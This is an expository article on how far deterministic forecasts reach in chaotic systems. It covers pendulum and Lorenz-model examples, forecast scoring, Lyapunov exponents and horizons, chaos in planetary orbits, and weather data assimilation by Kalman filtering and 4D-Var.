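# Predicting the future from a model of the present: how far deterministic forecasts can reach in chaotic systems

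## What does it take to predict the future from a model of the present?

To make a deterministic forecast, a forecaster measures the present state of a system and uses equations for how it changes to calculate the quantities of interest at a later time. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting state always gives the same forecast. Astronomers and weather services both use this method, but astronomers can date eclipses centuries ahead, while a detailed weather forecast loses most of its value after about ten days.

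Chaos causes much of that difference. Chaotic motion follows exact rules and stays within bounds, but nearly identical starting points separate exponentially on average. Weather is the best-documented case because weather services check their forecasts every day against what happened.

### Encode, evolve, decode

The *state* of a system is the full set of numbers that, together with the system's equations, determines what it does next. The state of a pendulum consists of two numbers, the angle of the string and the speed at which that angle is changing. The angle alone is not enough, because at the lowest point of the swing it is the same whether the bob is moving left or right. For a computer model of the atmosphere, the state is the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity at every point of a grid that covers the globe and extends upwards through many layers.

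A forecast has three steps. Encoding turns measurements into a starting state, x(0). Evolving carries that state forward with a rule:

x(t) = F_t(x(0))

Here t is the *lead time*, how far ahead of the starting moment the forecast looks, and F_t is whatever procedure takes any state to the state a time t later. Decoding then computes *observables*, quantities that someone can measure, such as the rainfall at an airport:

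y = h(x)

Many different states can give the same rainfall at one airport, so a forecaster cannot invert h to recover the state from a single reading.

The rule F_t usually comes from a differential equation. Rosen (1985), in *On Information and Complexity*, writes this equation in the standard form dx/dt = f(x), which gives each state's rate of change. Adding up those changes over time (integration) gives the state at any later moment. The function f also contains parameters, such as the length of the pendulum's string, and some of these describe the surroundings instead of the system. Rosen notes that outside influences obey their own laws, so the forecaster has to supply them separately. Sunlight is one such influence on the atmosphere.

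### A forecast that works

Take a bob on a string one metre long, swinging through a few degrees without friction. Write θ for the angle from the vertical and v for its rate of change. For small swings the equation of motion is d²θ/dt² = −ω²θ, where ω² is the strength of gravity divided by the length of the string. That makes ω about 3.13 radians per second, and one full swing, there and back, takes 2.01 seconds. In this case F_t has an exact formula:

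θ(t) = θ(0) cos ωt + (v(0)/ω) sin ωt

v(t) = v(0) cos ωt − ω θ(0) sin ωt

Suppose someone releases the bob from rest at 5.00 degrees and the forecaster misreads the angle as 5.05, an error of one per cent. Sixty seconds later, the formula puts the bob at 4.21 degrees for the true starting angle and 4.25 degrees for the measured one. These angles correspond to sideways distances of 7.34 and 7.41 centimetres from the centre. The error is still one per cent, and in this equation it would be the same after an hour.

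Because the equation is linear, the difference between two solutions is itself a solution. The error therefore behaves like a frictionless pendulum swinging by 0.05 degrees, and does not grow. In the exact equation, though, wider swings take slightly longer, so the forecast and the real bob gradually slip out of step. After roughly 170 swings, or more than five minutes, this adds an error of another one per cent of the swing. This error grows in proportion to time, so a forecaster can tolerate it for a long while.

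### The modelling relation

Robert Rosen (1934–1998), the theoretical biologist who wrote the 1985 paper, put the general condition for a successful prediction into a diagram that he called the modelling relation. On one side stands a natural system, such as a real pendulum, and on the other a formal system, such as the equation above. The physiologist Mikulecky, in *The modeling relation*, numbers the four arrows. Arrow 1 is causation, the real system running its course. Arrow 2 encodes the real system into the formal one, arrow 3 is inference inside the formal system, and arrow 4 decodes the result back into something to compare with the world. The prediction succeeds when

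1 = 2 + 3 + 4

where the plus signs mean "followed by". Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes: both routes lead to the same place. For a forecast, this means that encoding, inferring and decoding gives the same result as letting the real system run and then measuring it. The value h(F_t(x(0))) has to match the instrument reading at time t.

Mikulecky points out in *When Will a Modeling Relation Commute?* that Rosen never defined commuting, which leaves open how closely a prediction must match the outcome, and concludes that accepting or rejecting a model is very subjective. This seems right, but the subjective part can be reduced to an explicit choice of how much error to accept, after which we can calculate whether a forecast is good enough. An error of 0.7 millimetres in the pendulum forecast doesn't matter to someone who wants to catch the bob, but it is too large for someone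 aiming a laser at a scratch on it.

A model's predictions can be tested only by comparing them with reality. Judith Rosen (2022), in *Robert Rosen's Anticipatory Systems Theory*, stresses that nothing in the formal system itself shows whether its predictions are reliable. She adds that a good model can become unreliable because the natural system keeps changing after the modeller has encoded it. For example, a navigation map that was correct last week will direct drivers onto a mountain road that a rock slide has since destroyed.

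A model's agreement with a system does not show that its assumptions are right, because models built on quite different assumptions might agree equally well, as Siekmann (2017) observes in *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*. Models also rest on assumptions known to be false. The pendulum equation, for example, treats the bob as a point mass, which is justified only by the equation's success in use. Robert Rosen held that a model's internal logic should mirror the causes at work in the real system, and he called a procedure that merely reproduces the behaviour a simulation. Siekmann doubts that anyone could verify such a mirroring. Reproducing the behaviour can be enough for forecasting. Greek astronomers predicted the motions of the planets fairly accurately without knowing what caused them. But forecasts made this way may fail under conditions unlike any in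 which someone has checked them.

Rosen also held that describing a system by states and laws works only for a special class of systems. He argued that organisms have no fixed set of possible states, so such a description can approximate them only locally and for a time. Louie and Poli (2017), in *Complex Systems*, defend the same position. Siekmann is not convinced that Rosen had found an alternative to mechanistic modelling, and treats Rosen's definition of life as a hypothesis still to be tested. This dispute is about biology. For planets and air, physics supplies both the state and the laws, and forecasting is difficult for other reasons.

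### Laplace's demon

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the most famous description of a perfect forecaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* quotes a text of 1820 in which he imagines an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and can analyse all these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", in the past or the future. Later writers call it Laplace's demon. In the terms used above, it has the complete state (which must include velocities, as the photograph of the pendulum shows), the exact rule F_t, and unlimited capacity to compute.

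*Determinism* means that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. *Predictability* means that a forecaster can compute the future from what they are able to know, in time for the result to be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that for humans and other finite agents the two are "simply not logically connected at all", and rejects the philosopher Karl Popper's definition of determinism in terms of predictability.

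Whether a system follows exact laws is a separate question from whether we can predict it. A chaotic system can obey exact laws and still be impossible to forecast far ahead if its present state is measured with any error, however small. Physics has no rule for when a particular atom of caesium-137 will decay, yet anyone can predict that about half of a large sample will decay within thirty years. So a failed weather forecast is not evidence that the atmosphere behaves randomly, and even if the atmosphere follows strict laws, that is no reason to expect a good forecast for next month.

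Forecasters cannot come close to even the first of the demon's advantages. Influences can arrive at the speed of light, so a description of the present that determines everything that will happen here over the next month would have to cover a sphere one light-month in radius. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that no intelligence inside a world like ours, not even an infinite one, could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future. Real forecasters limit themselves to one part of the world over a limited stretch of time, and treat everything else as an outside influence. Whether they can succeed depends on the system and on how much error they can accept.

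### State space, attractors and climatology

Each possible state of a system is a point in its *state space*, which has one dimension for each number in the state. The pendulum's state space is a plane, with the angle along one axis and its rate of change along the other. As the system moves, its state traces a path called a *trajectory*. For the frictionless pendulum, this is a closed loop around the point of rest, with a different loop for each size of swing. In a deterministic system whose rule does not change with time, two different trajectories can never cross, because the crossing point would be a single state with two futures.

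With friction, the loops become spirals, and every trajectory winds in towards the point of rest. That point is the pendulum's *attractor*, the set of states that a system settles into and then stays in. In a pendulum clock, a weight or spring replaces the energy that friction removes, so the attractor is a loop. The pendulum settles into the same regular swing whether the owner starts it with a gentle push or a firm one.

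Sunlight drives the atmosphere, while friction and heat loss to space damp it. The atmosphere too stays in a small part of its state space, though that part is far more complicated than a loop. A weather model's state space includes a July afternoon at minus forty degrees across the whole Sahara, but the weather never reaches that state. Within the region it does visit, the atmosphere keeps changing without settling into an exactly repeating cycle.

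Someone who records an observable for long enough learns how often each value occurs. The long-term distribution of values for a place and season is its *climatology*. It can be used as a forecast without a model or any knowledge of today's weather. For example, the forecast for any day next July is what July is usually like. This forecast is vague, but it does not get worse with lead time, which makes it the natural baseline for other forecasts. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide to checking forecasts, distinguishes accuracy, which is closeness to what happened, from skill, which is accuracy relative to a reference forecast. A forecaster who predicts no rain in a desert can be right every day for months and still have no skill relative to climatology, which gives nearly the same forecast.

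### Scoring a forecast

The simplest measure of accuracy is the *root-mean-square error*, or RMSE. In the form that ECMWF uses (the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs one of the leading global models), it is

RMSE = √( Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − vᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ )

where fᵢ is the forecast value at place i, vᵢ is the value that later verifies it, and wᵢ is a weight, for instance for the area that each place represents. Squaring makes large misses count heavily. Four forecasts that miss by 1, 1, 1 and 5 degrees have an average miss of 2 degrees but an RMSE of about 2.6.

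The other common measure asks whether the forecast has the right pattern. Correlating forecasts directly with observations would flatter the forecaster, as ECMWF (2015) explains, because any model that makes January colder than July would score well. Meteorologists therefore subtract the climatological average cᵢ from both sides first. What remains is the anomaly, the departure from normal, and the *anomaly correlation* (ACC) is

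ACC = Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − cᵢ)(vᵢ − cᵢ) / √( Σ wᵢ (fᵢ − cᵢ)² · Σ wᵢ (vᵢ − cᵢ)² )

It is 1 when the predicted pattern of departures is exactly right and around 0 when it bears no relation to the real one. A negative value means that the forecast tended to put warmth where there was cold. (In its routine scoring ECMWF also subtracts the average over the area from each term, which makes little difference when the model has no strong overall bias.)

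A little algebra connects the two scores. Suppose the forecast anomalies are typically as large as the real ones, and call that typical size A. Someone who always predicts the climatological average then has an RMSE of exactly A, while the model's forecast has

RMSE = A √( 2 (1 − ACC) )

| Anomaly correlation | RMSE compared with climatology | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | Skill in large-scale weather patterns |
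| 0.6 | 0.89 | Customary limit of usefulness |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | No more accurate than climatology |
| 0 | 1.41 | No relation between forecast and weather |

In the last row, a realistic forecast that has lost all connection with the real weather is 41 per cent worse than a forecast of average conditions, because it puts storms in the wrong places. The error then stops growing, since the model and the atmosphere both stay within the climate's range.

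The customary threshold is 0.6. Below it, according to ECMWF, the predicted positions of features such as highs and lows have no forecasting value. The number is a rule of thumb based on experience. As the table shows, a forecast at the threshold has an RMSE only about a tenth lower than climatology's. According to the current edition of ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide*, which covers products issued after May 2026, a single run of the centre's physics-based model typically falls to 0.6 around day eight or nine. The average of many runs from slightly different starting conditions falls to 0.6 around day ten.

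Part of that advantage comes from smoothing. Averaging blurs the small features that individual runs tend to misplace, and a blurred forecast scores a lower RMSE than a sharp one with a storm in the wrong place. For this reason, ECMWF warns that making a model more realistic can increase its measured error. Scores also depend on the weather. The anomaly correlation tends to be high when a strong, unusual pattern sits over a region and low when conditions are near normal, even if the forecasts are made with equal care.

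The *forecast horizon* is the lead time at which a forecast stops beating a stated baseline, so it depends on the choice of baseline and score. For example, the same set of forecasts has a later horizon when the cutoff is an anomaly correlation of 0.5 than when it is 0.6.

### Where error enters

A forecast may miss because the equations are wrong, because nobody measured part of the state, or because the measurements of the rest were inaccurate. The forecast's score alone is not enough to identify the cause.

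The pendulum shows how easily the equations can be the largest source of error. For swings of five degrees, the true period is about 0.05 per cent longer than the small-swing formula gives. After one minute, even a forecast that starts from perfect measurements is wrong by a quarter of a degree, six times the error caused by misreading the release angle. Entering a slightly wrong string length could cancel this error for swings of five degrees, but it would make the forecast for swings of one degree worse. An error in the equations that no choice of parameters removes is called a structural model error.

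Forecast errors caused by an unmeasured part of the state can look very much like errors caused by a wrong equation. Rosen's 1985 paper describes two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws, supposed that their description of the solar system was missing something, and found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, but no adjustment within Newton's theory worked, and general relativity had to replace Newton's equations.

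The remaining source of error is in the starting values of the quantities that forecasters do measure, since no instrument is perfectly accurate. How much this error affects the forecast depends on the rule that determines how the system changes. The pendulum's rule keeps a one per cent error close to one per cent for minutes, but in a chaotic system such as the weather, an error far too small to measure grows exponentially until it is as large as the normal variation in the weather.

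## How fast does a small error in the starting state grow?

### A run restarted with rounded numbers

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came across exponential error growth by accident. In the 1950s some forecasters held that a linear formula fitted to past weather could predict as well as the equations of physics. Lorenz doubted this and decided to test it on weather simulated by a computer. Any statistical method can predict a sequence that repeats exactly, so he needed equations whose solutions never repeat. He eventually found a set with twelve variables.

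Lorenz (2005), in *The Essence of Chaos*, recalls that he later wanted to look at part of a run in more detail, so he typed in a row of numbers from an earlier printout and restarted the machine. An hour later, the computer had simulated about two months of weather, and the new numbers were nothing like the old ones. He suspected a weak vacuum tube, but the two printouts had diverged gradually. They agreed at first, then differed in the last decimal place, and then in the place before that. The computer calculated with more digits than it printed, so the numbers he had typed were rounded. According to Gleick's *Chaos*, a popular history from 1987, its memory held 0.506127 where Lorenz had typed 0.506.

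The differences doubled about every four days, and all resemblance disappeared during the second month. If the model's variables typically range over about one unit, an error of 0.000127 needs thirteen doublings to become as large as the weather's own variation. At four days each, that takes 52 days, which falls in the second month.

Gleick dates Lorenz's discovery to the winter of 1961, as do many later accounts. That is too late, because Lorenz described the effect at a conference in Tokyo in 1960, after the meteorologist Bert Bolin asked whether he had tried changing the starting conditions slightly. *The Saltzman–Lorenz Exchange in 1961* (Lewis and Lakshmivarahan, 2024) places the discovery in 1959.

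### The three equations of 1963

Lorenz wanted a simpler example. In 1961 he visited Barry Saltzman, a meteorologist in Connecticut who was modelling convection with seven variables. One of Saltzman's solutions refused to settle down, and in that solution four of the seven variables soon shrank to almost nothing. Lorenz kept the other three. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, gives the resulting equations:

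dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

Lorenz's equations describe a layer of fluid between a warm lower surface and a cooler upper one. Warm fluid rises and cold fluid sinks, forming a turning roll. X is the strength of the circulation, and its sign gives the direction of turning. Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents. Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady decrease with height. The constant σ is the ratio of the fluid's viscosity to its thermal conductivity, b depends on the shape of the roll, and r is the strength of the heating relative to the level at which convection begins. Lorenz set σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28.

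The products XZ and XY make the equations nonlinear, so a small error can grow large, whereas it stays small in the linear pendulum equation.

With these values of σ and b, the roll can turn steadily as long as r is below 24.74. When r is 28, any slight disturbance of the steady motion grows. Lorenz computed one solution for 6,000 small time steps. For the first 1,650 or so, the fluid mostly circulated in one direction, in pulses that slowly became stronger. Then it began reversing at irregular intervals, sometimes after one pulse and sometimes after three or more. Lorenz warned that the equations are too simple to describe real convection under such strong heating, and used them as an example of how a deterministic system can behave.

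The solution stays within bounds and soon settles onto an attractor that looks like two thin surfaces joined at the bottom. During one circuit of the attractor, any small region of states shrinks to about 0.00007 of its original volume. Nearby states can still separate, because the region stretches in one direction while it gets much thinner in another. Since the region cannot stretch beyond the attractor, it has to fold back on itself. Motter and Campbell (2013), in *Chaos at fifty*, compare this stretching and folding to a baker kneading dough.

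Lorenz measured the stretching by listing the successive peaks of Z. The height of each peak almost exactly determined the height of the next. He then replaced this relationship with an idealised rule for a number M between 0 and 1. The next value is 2M if M is below one half and 2(1 − M) if M is above one half. Under this rule, a small error in M doubles at every step.

He also gave a general argument that did not depend on these three equations. A system that stays within bounds must eventually return very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences always stayed small, it would repeat its earlier behaviour almost exactly from then on. So a bounded system that never settles into repetition must magnify small differences.

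Lorenz concluded that if the atmosphere is such a system, no method can predict its sufficiently distant future unless forecasters know the present exactly. He added that nobody could be certain that the atmosphere never repeats, since nobody has observed it forever. His results also didn't show how far away the "sufficiently distant" future was. He wrote that for the atmosphere it could be "a few days or a few centuries". Narrowing that range requires knowing how fast errors grow.

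### From growth rate to forecast horizon

Let δ be the initial error, meaning the distance in state space between the true state and the one the forecast starts from. In a chaotic system, the distance d(t) after time t is roughly

d(t) ≈ δ e^(λt)

as long as it remains small. The constant λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, which takes its name from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Its exact definition is

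λ = lim(t→∞) lim(δ→0) (1/t) ln( d(t)/δ )

Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* that the order of the limits matters. Letting δ shrink to zero first keeps the two trajectories close however long we follow them. If we instead fixed δ and let the time increase, the distance would stop growing once it was as large as the attractor, and dividing its logarithm by an ever longer time would give zero in the limit. Taking the long-time limit second then averages over periods of fast and slow growth.

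A positive λ in a system that stays within bounds is the usual sign of chaos. The *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ, is how long a tiny error takes to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72. The error doubles in 0.69 Lyapunov times and grows tenfold in 2.3.

Now suppose that a forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ, the largest error that its user can tolerate. The forecast horizon T is the time at which δ e^(λT) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

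T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Since δ appears only inside the logarithm, reducing the initial error by a factor k always adds (ln k)/λ to the horizon, however accurate the measurements already were. Doubling the horizon requires squaring the ratio Δ/δ. If the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable error, it must fall to a millionth of the tolerable error to double the horizon, and to a trillionth to double it again.

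If a pendulum forecast uses a slightly wrong period, its error grows in proportion to time, so making the error in the period ten times smaller makes the forecast last ten times as long. In a chaotic system, by contrast, making the initial error ten times smaller adds 2.3 Lyapunov times, no matter how long the forecast lasted before.

Lorenz later measured error growth in ECMWF's weather model. Emanuel (2011), in *Edward Norton Lorenz*, reports that errors in the pressure pattern a few kilometres above the ground doubled in two to three days. At that rate, halving the error in the starting state extends the forecast by two to three days. Lorenz warned that the doubling time might shorten as models included finer features of the weather, because errors in those features grow faster.

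### A worked example

The logistic map is a rule that takes a number x between 0 and 1 to

x → 4x(1 − x)

The biologist Robert May studied closely related rules as models of insect populations. A small population multiplies freely, while a very large one runs out of food and is small again the next year.

The Lyapunov exponent of this map is exactly ln 2, or about 0.693 per step. Substituting x = sin²(πM/2) and applying the identity sin 2a = 2 sin a cos a turns the logistic map into Lorenz's idealised rule for M. Small errors in M double at every step, so after n steps they have grown by a factor of 2ⁿ = e^(n ln 2). Switching between M and x changes the size of the error at a given step but not its long-run growth rate.

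If the starting value is wrong by 10⁻⁶ and the largest tolerable error is 0.1, the horizon is

T = ln(0.1/10⁻⁶) / ln 2 = 11.51/0.693 = 16.6

or about 17 steps. Measuring a thousand times better, to 10⁻⁹, raises this to 26.6. All that extra precision is worth only ten more steps.

The table compares the formula with two actual runs, one starting at 0.300000 and the other at 0.300001.

| Step | First run | Second run | Actual difference | Difference if it doubled every step |
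|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087926 | 0.000020 | 0.000032 |
| 10 | 0.043422 | 0.042968 | 0.00045 | 0.0010 |
| 15 | 0.176954 | 0.150514 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| 16 | 0.582565 | 0.511438 | 0.071 | 0.066 |
| 17 | 0.972732 | 0.999477 | 0.027 | 0.13 |
| 18 | 0.106097 | 0.002092 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.941785 | 0.033125 | 0.91 | 1.0 |

The difference between the two runs passes 0.1 at step 18, one step later than the formula predicts. At step 20, one run is near the top of the range and the other near the bottom.

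Computers round every result, and chaos magnifies these rounding errors too. Long calculations of a chaotic system can still be useful. Motter and Campbell explain that, for a given stretch of time, the computed trajectory stays close to an exact trajectory that starts from a slightly different state. Lorenz's second run was therefore just as good an example of his model's weather as the first, though neither would have been reliable as a long forecast from one particular starting state.

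### Where the formula goes wrong

Between steps 16 and 17 in the table, the difference between the runs fell by more than half. One step of the logistic map multiplies a small error by 4 − 8x, ignoring the sign. This factor is close to 4 near the ends of the range and zero at the midpoint. Errors shrink when x is between 3/8 and 5/8, as it was in both runs at step 16. The state is in that interval about one step in six. The Lyapunov exponent averages over all these steps, so it describes a typical forecast over a long time but can be badly wrong about a particular one.

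The rate of error growth also varies in Lorenz's convection model. While the fluid pulses gently around a steady roll, two nearby states stay close for many pulses. They separate quickly when a pulse reverses the flow in one but is slightly too weak to reverse it in the other. A forecast that starts in the gentle phase can stay accurate much longer than one that starts just before a possible reversal, even with equally accurate measurements.

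The formula also lets the error grow without limit. At step 20 it gives an error of 1.05, but two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. In any chaotic system, the growth slows and then stops as the error approaches the size of the attractor. The formula is a good guide only if Δ is well below that size.

In the atmosphere, the growth rate of tiny errors can be almost useless for predicting how fast large ones grow. The Lyapunov exponent normally reflects the fastest motions in a system, which in turbulent air are those of the smallest eddies, just before friction turns their motion into heat. Valadão and colleagues estimate the exponent of a turbulent flow as √Re/T₀, where T₀ is the turnover time of the largest eddies and Re is the Reynolds number, which compares the flow's momentum with the effect of viscosity. They take a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre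 across, which give a Re of about a billion and a T₀ of 100 seconds. The Lyapunov time is then about three thousandths of a second.

That rate applies only to wind errors below about six centimetres per second, the typical speed of the smallest eddies. If errors in the weather kept growing that fast, no forecast would last even a second. Once the errors in the smallest eddies reach that speed, they stop growing, and larger, slower eddies determine how fast the total error grows. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times*, a paper on turbulence, describes this growth as a sequence of exponentials with varying rates. A forecast can therefore stay useful for far longer than the Lyapunov time.

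A simpler example in *Predictability* joins a regular system weakly to a chaotic one. The chaotic part's error soon reaches its maximum and can then disturb the regular part only through the weak link. But the formula, applied to the whole system, wrongly gives the regular part the same short horizon however weak the link is. For such systems, researchers use the *finite-size Lyapunov exponent*, which gives a separate growth rate for each size of error. Smaller errors grow faster in the atmosphere, so even perfecting the measurements may extend forecasts only up to a fixed limit.

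### Lyapunov times of real systems

Lyapunov times range from trillionths of a second to millions of years. The last column of the table shows how much longer a forecast would last if the initial error were a thousand times smaller, provided the formula holds throughout.

| System | Lyapunov time | Gain from measuring 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| Pluto's orbit | 20 million years | 140 million years |
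| Orbits of the inner planets | 5 million years | 35 million years |
| Orbit of the asteroid 36 Atalante | 4,000 years | 28,000 years |
| Tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion | 36 days | 250 days |
| A chaotic chemical reaction | 5.4 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Chaotic oscillations in a fluid | 2 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Molecules in a cubic centimetre of argon | 37 trillionths of a second | 260 trillionths of a second |

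Knowing that a system is chaotic therefore does not tell us whether we can forecast it usefully. Over a thousand years, chaos magnifies an error in the orbits of the inner planets by about 0.02 per cent, too little to interfere with predicting eclipses.

### Chaos in the Solar System

Astronomers' older calculations could not reveal chaos in the planets' orbits because they treated each orbit as a sum of regular cycles (Zeebe and Kocken, 2024, *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences*). In 1988 Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom used a purpose-built computer, the Digital Orrery, to follow the outer planets through 845 million years, and found that Pluto's motion is chaotic. A year later Jacques Laskar found a Lyapunov time of only about five million years for the inner Solar System (Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars).

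An error of one centimetre in a planet's starting position would grow to about the distance between the Earth and the Sun in 90 to 150 million years, according to Zeebe and Kocken. The horizon formula gives the same range. The distance is 1.5 × 10¹³ centimetres, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 30, so the growth takes about 30 Lyapunov times. That is 91 million years if the Lyapunov time is three million years, and 152 million if it is five million. Locating the planet a hundred million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would add only 92 million years to the longer time, a small fraction of the Solar System's age of about 4,600 million years.

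Reconstructions of the Earth's orbit are reliable for only about the last 50 million years. They contain errors in the planets' masses and in the equations, as well as in the starting positions.

Five million years is only a typical value. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar, 2023) discusses a large set of simulated futures, all starting from almost identical orbits. After five billion years, the most common Lyapunov time in the set was about four million years, but in one per cent of the futures it was more than ten million. The value does not converge even over the lifetime of the Solar System, so the infinite-time limit in the definition has little physical meaning here.

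Forecasts lose detail about some features of the orbits much sooner than others. Errors grow mostly in the angles, such as the direction in which an orbit's long axis points. The size of each orbit hardly changes, and its shape and tilt change slowly. A state has one Lyapunov exponent for each of its dimensions, and each exponent describes a different direction of error. Mogavero and colleagues calculated all of them for a simplified model of the inner planets. The slowest growth had a timescale of about 500 million years, a hundred times longer than the fastest. They traced this slow growth to certain combinations of the orbits' shapes and tilts that stay nearly constant. The giant outer planets move so regularly that the model could represent their orbits as fixed sums of cycles.

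Zeebe and Kocken argue that the evidence no longer supports treating a cycle of about 405,000 years in the Earth's orbit as a stable clock for all periods. The orbit becomes more and less elongated over this cycle, which leaves traces in layers of sediment. Geologists have long hoped that the cycle would remain predictable for far longer than the orbit as a whole, and many relied on it even for the distant past.

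Forecasts of whether the planets will keep their present arrangement reach much further than forecasts of where each planet will be. Mercury could collide with another planet or leave the Solar System if its orbit became elongated enough. Astronomers have calculated many possible futures and put the chance of either outcome at about one per cent over the next five billion years, a thousand times the Lyapunov time.

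## How is the present state found when only part of it can be measured?

### Nine billion numbers to fill in

As of the May 2026 upgrade, ECMWF's global model divides the atmosphere into 137 layers, each with about 6.6 million grid points some nine kilometres apart. With ten variables at every point, the state is about nine billion numbers. According to ECMWF's *Observations*, the centre receives about 800 million observations a day, and 60 million are available to the forecasting system after quality control. That is about one observation for every 150 numbers in the state.

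Most of these observations come from satellites, which measure radiation rather than temperature or humidity directly. The strength of that radiation depends on conditions through a deep column of air, and many different sets of conditions would give the same reading.

The gap between what is measured and what must be estimated is smaller than the raw count suggests, because the air at one grid point usually resembles the air at the next. Even so, a global assimilation system has to estimate around a billion values, according to ECMWF. Countless states fit today's observations equally well, so choosing among them takes more information, most of which comes from the previous forecast.

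### The assimilation cycle

*Data assimilation* combines a short forecast with new observations to estimate the present state. ECMWF repeats the following cycle every twelve hours.

1. The model runs forward a few hours from the last estimate of the state. This short forecast, the *background*, has a value for every variable at every grid point.
2. The function h computes what each instrument would read if the background were correct. For a satellite, it calculates the radiation that such an atmosphere would send upwards.
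3. Subtracting these computed readings from the real ones gives the *innovations*.
4. The assimilation system adjusts the background to reduce the innovations. The size of each adjustment depends on how large the errors in the background and in the observation usually are. The result is the *analysis*, the new estimate of the state.
5. The model runs forward from the analysis. This run supplies both the forecast and the background for the next cycle.

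In the simplest version of this cycle, each observation is used only once, according to lecture notes from University College Dublin. Its effect lasts longer because the background carries it forward. If a ship recorded a storm yesterday, the storm is still in today's background even when no ship is near it. ECMWF's machine-learned weather model also needs a starting state from data assimilation (Dance, 2025).

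### A one-variable update

Suppose that the background temperature at an airport is 15 °C, with a typical error (standard deviation) σ_b of 2 degrees. A thermometer there reads 18 °C, with a typical error σ_o of 1 degree. That error includes the difference between one spot on the airfield and the average over a whole grid cell. If both errors are unbiased and independent, the best estimate is

T_a = T_b + W (T_o − T_b), with W = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²)

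Here W = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so the analysis moves 80 per cent of the way from the background to the thermometer, to 17.4 °C. The variance of the new estimate is

σ_a² = (1 − W) σ_b² = 0.2 × 4 = 0.8

This gives a typical error of 0.89 degrees. The combined estimate is more accurate than either source alone, even though the background was much less accurate than the other.

The same reading can correct the temperature at a place without a thermometer. Suppose the background's typical error over a nearby bay is also 2 degrees, and the errors at the two places have a correlation of 0.6. Their covariance is then 0.6 × 2 × 2 = 2.4. The correction over the bay is this covariance divided by σ_b² + σ_o², times the innovation of 3 degrees, which gives 2.4/5 × 3 = 1.4 degrees. The typical error over the bay falls from 2 degrees to 1.7. Most of the state is corrected in this way, using observations of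 other places or variables.

For a full state, the notes from the University of Reading (2026) give the update as

x_a = x_b + K (y − h(x_b)), with K = B Hᵀ (H B Hᵀ + R)⁻¹

The matrix B holds the variances and covariances of the background errors, R holds those of the observation errors, and H is a linear approximation to h. K, the *Kalman gain*, has the same role as W. The gain and the *Kalman filter* are named after the engineer Rudolf Kalman. The filter alternates this update with a forecast of both the state and its error variances.

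The forecast step matters because errors grow between observations in a chaotic system. The table continues the airport example with one new reading per cycle. From one reading to the next, the error in the estimate stays the same size in the middle column and doubles in the right-hand column.

| Readings used | Typical error if errors do not grow | Typical error if errors double between readings |
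|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.87 |

If errors grow by a factor g > 1 between readings, the variance of the estimate settles at σ_o²(1 − 1/g²), where σ_o is the standard deviation of the error in a single reading. For g = 2, the variance is 0.75σ_o², which gives a standard deviation of 0.87σ_o. Slower growth leaves a smaller error. With a reading every twelve hours and errors that double every two and a half days, the estimate's error settles at about half that of a single reading.

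According to Khare and Smith (2011) in *Data Assimilation*, the Kalman filter is the best possible method when the model is linear and perfect. A weather model is neither, and with a billion values in its state, the matrix B in the filter's formula has 10¹⁸ entries. That is too many to compute or store, so weather services use approximations.

### Four-dimensional variational assimilation

ECMWF's method since 1997, *4D-Var*, treats the update as a search for the state with the lowest penalty. In a simplified form with one variable, the penalty is

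J(x) = (x − x_b)²/σ_b² + Σ (yᵢ − h(Fᵢ(x)))²/σ_o²

The first term penalises departures from the background. The sum penalises departures from each observation, with Fᵢ advancing the trial state to the time of that observation. With only the thermometer reading, the penalty is (T − 15)²/4 + (T − 18)². It equals 9 at the background temperature and 2.25 at the thermometer reading. Its minimum is 1.8, at 17.4 °C, which is also the Kalman estimate.

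4D-Var, in which the fourth dimension is time, fits a whole trajectory to the observations from a twelve-hour window. ECMWF's earlier scheme treated all observations as if they came from one moment. If a coastal station records unexpectedly warm air at noon, and in the model this air was over the sea at six in the morning, the search tends to warm the air over the sea at six. The model's equations thus let observations at one place and time correct the state at another place and an earlier time.

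A companion program, the *adjoint* of the model, works backwards through the window from the mismatches and computes how a small change in each starting value would alter the penalty. This guides the search for a better starting state, since trying states at random would be impractical with a billion values to adjust. Running the search at full resolution still takes a lot of computing, so ECMWF uses the full model to compute the mismatches, finds a correction with a simplified linear model on a coarser grid, and then repeats the process. It currently does four of these minimisations.

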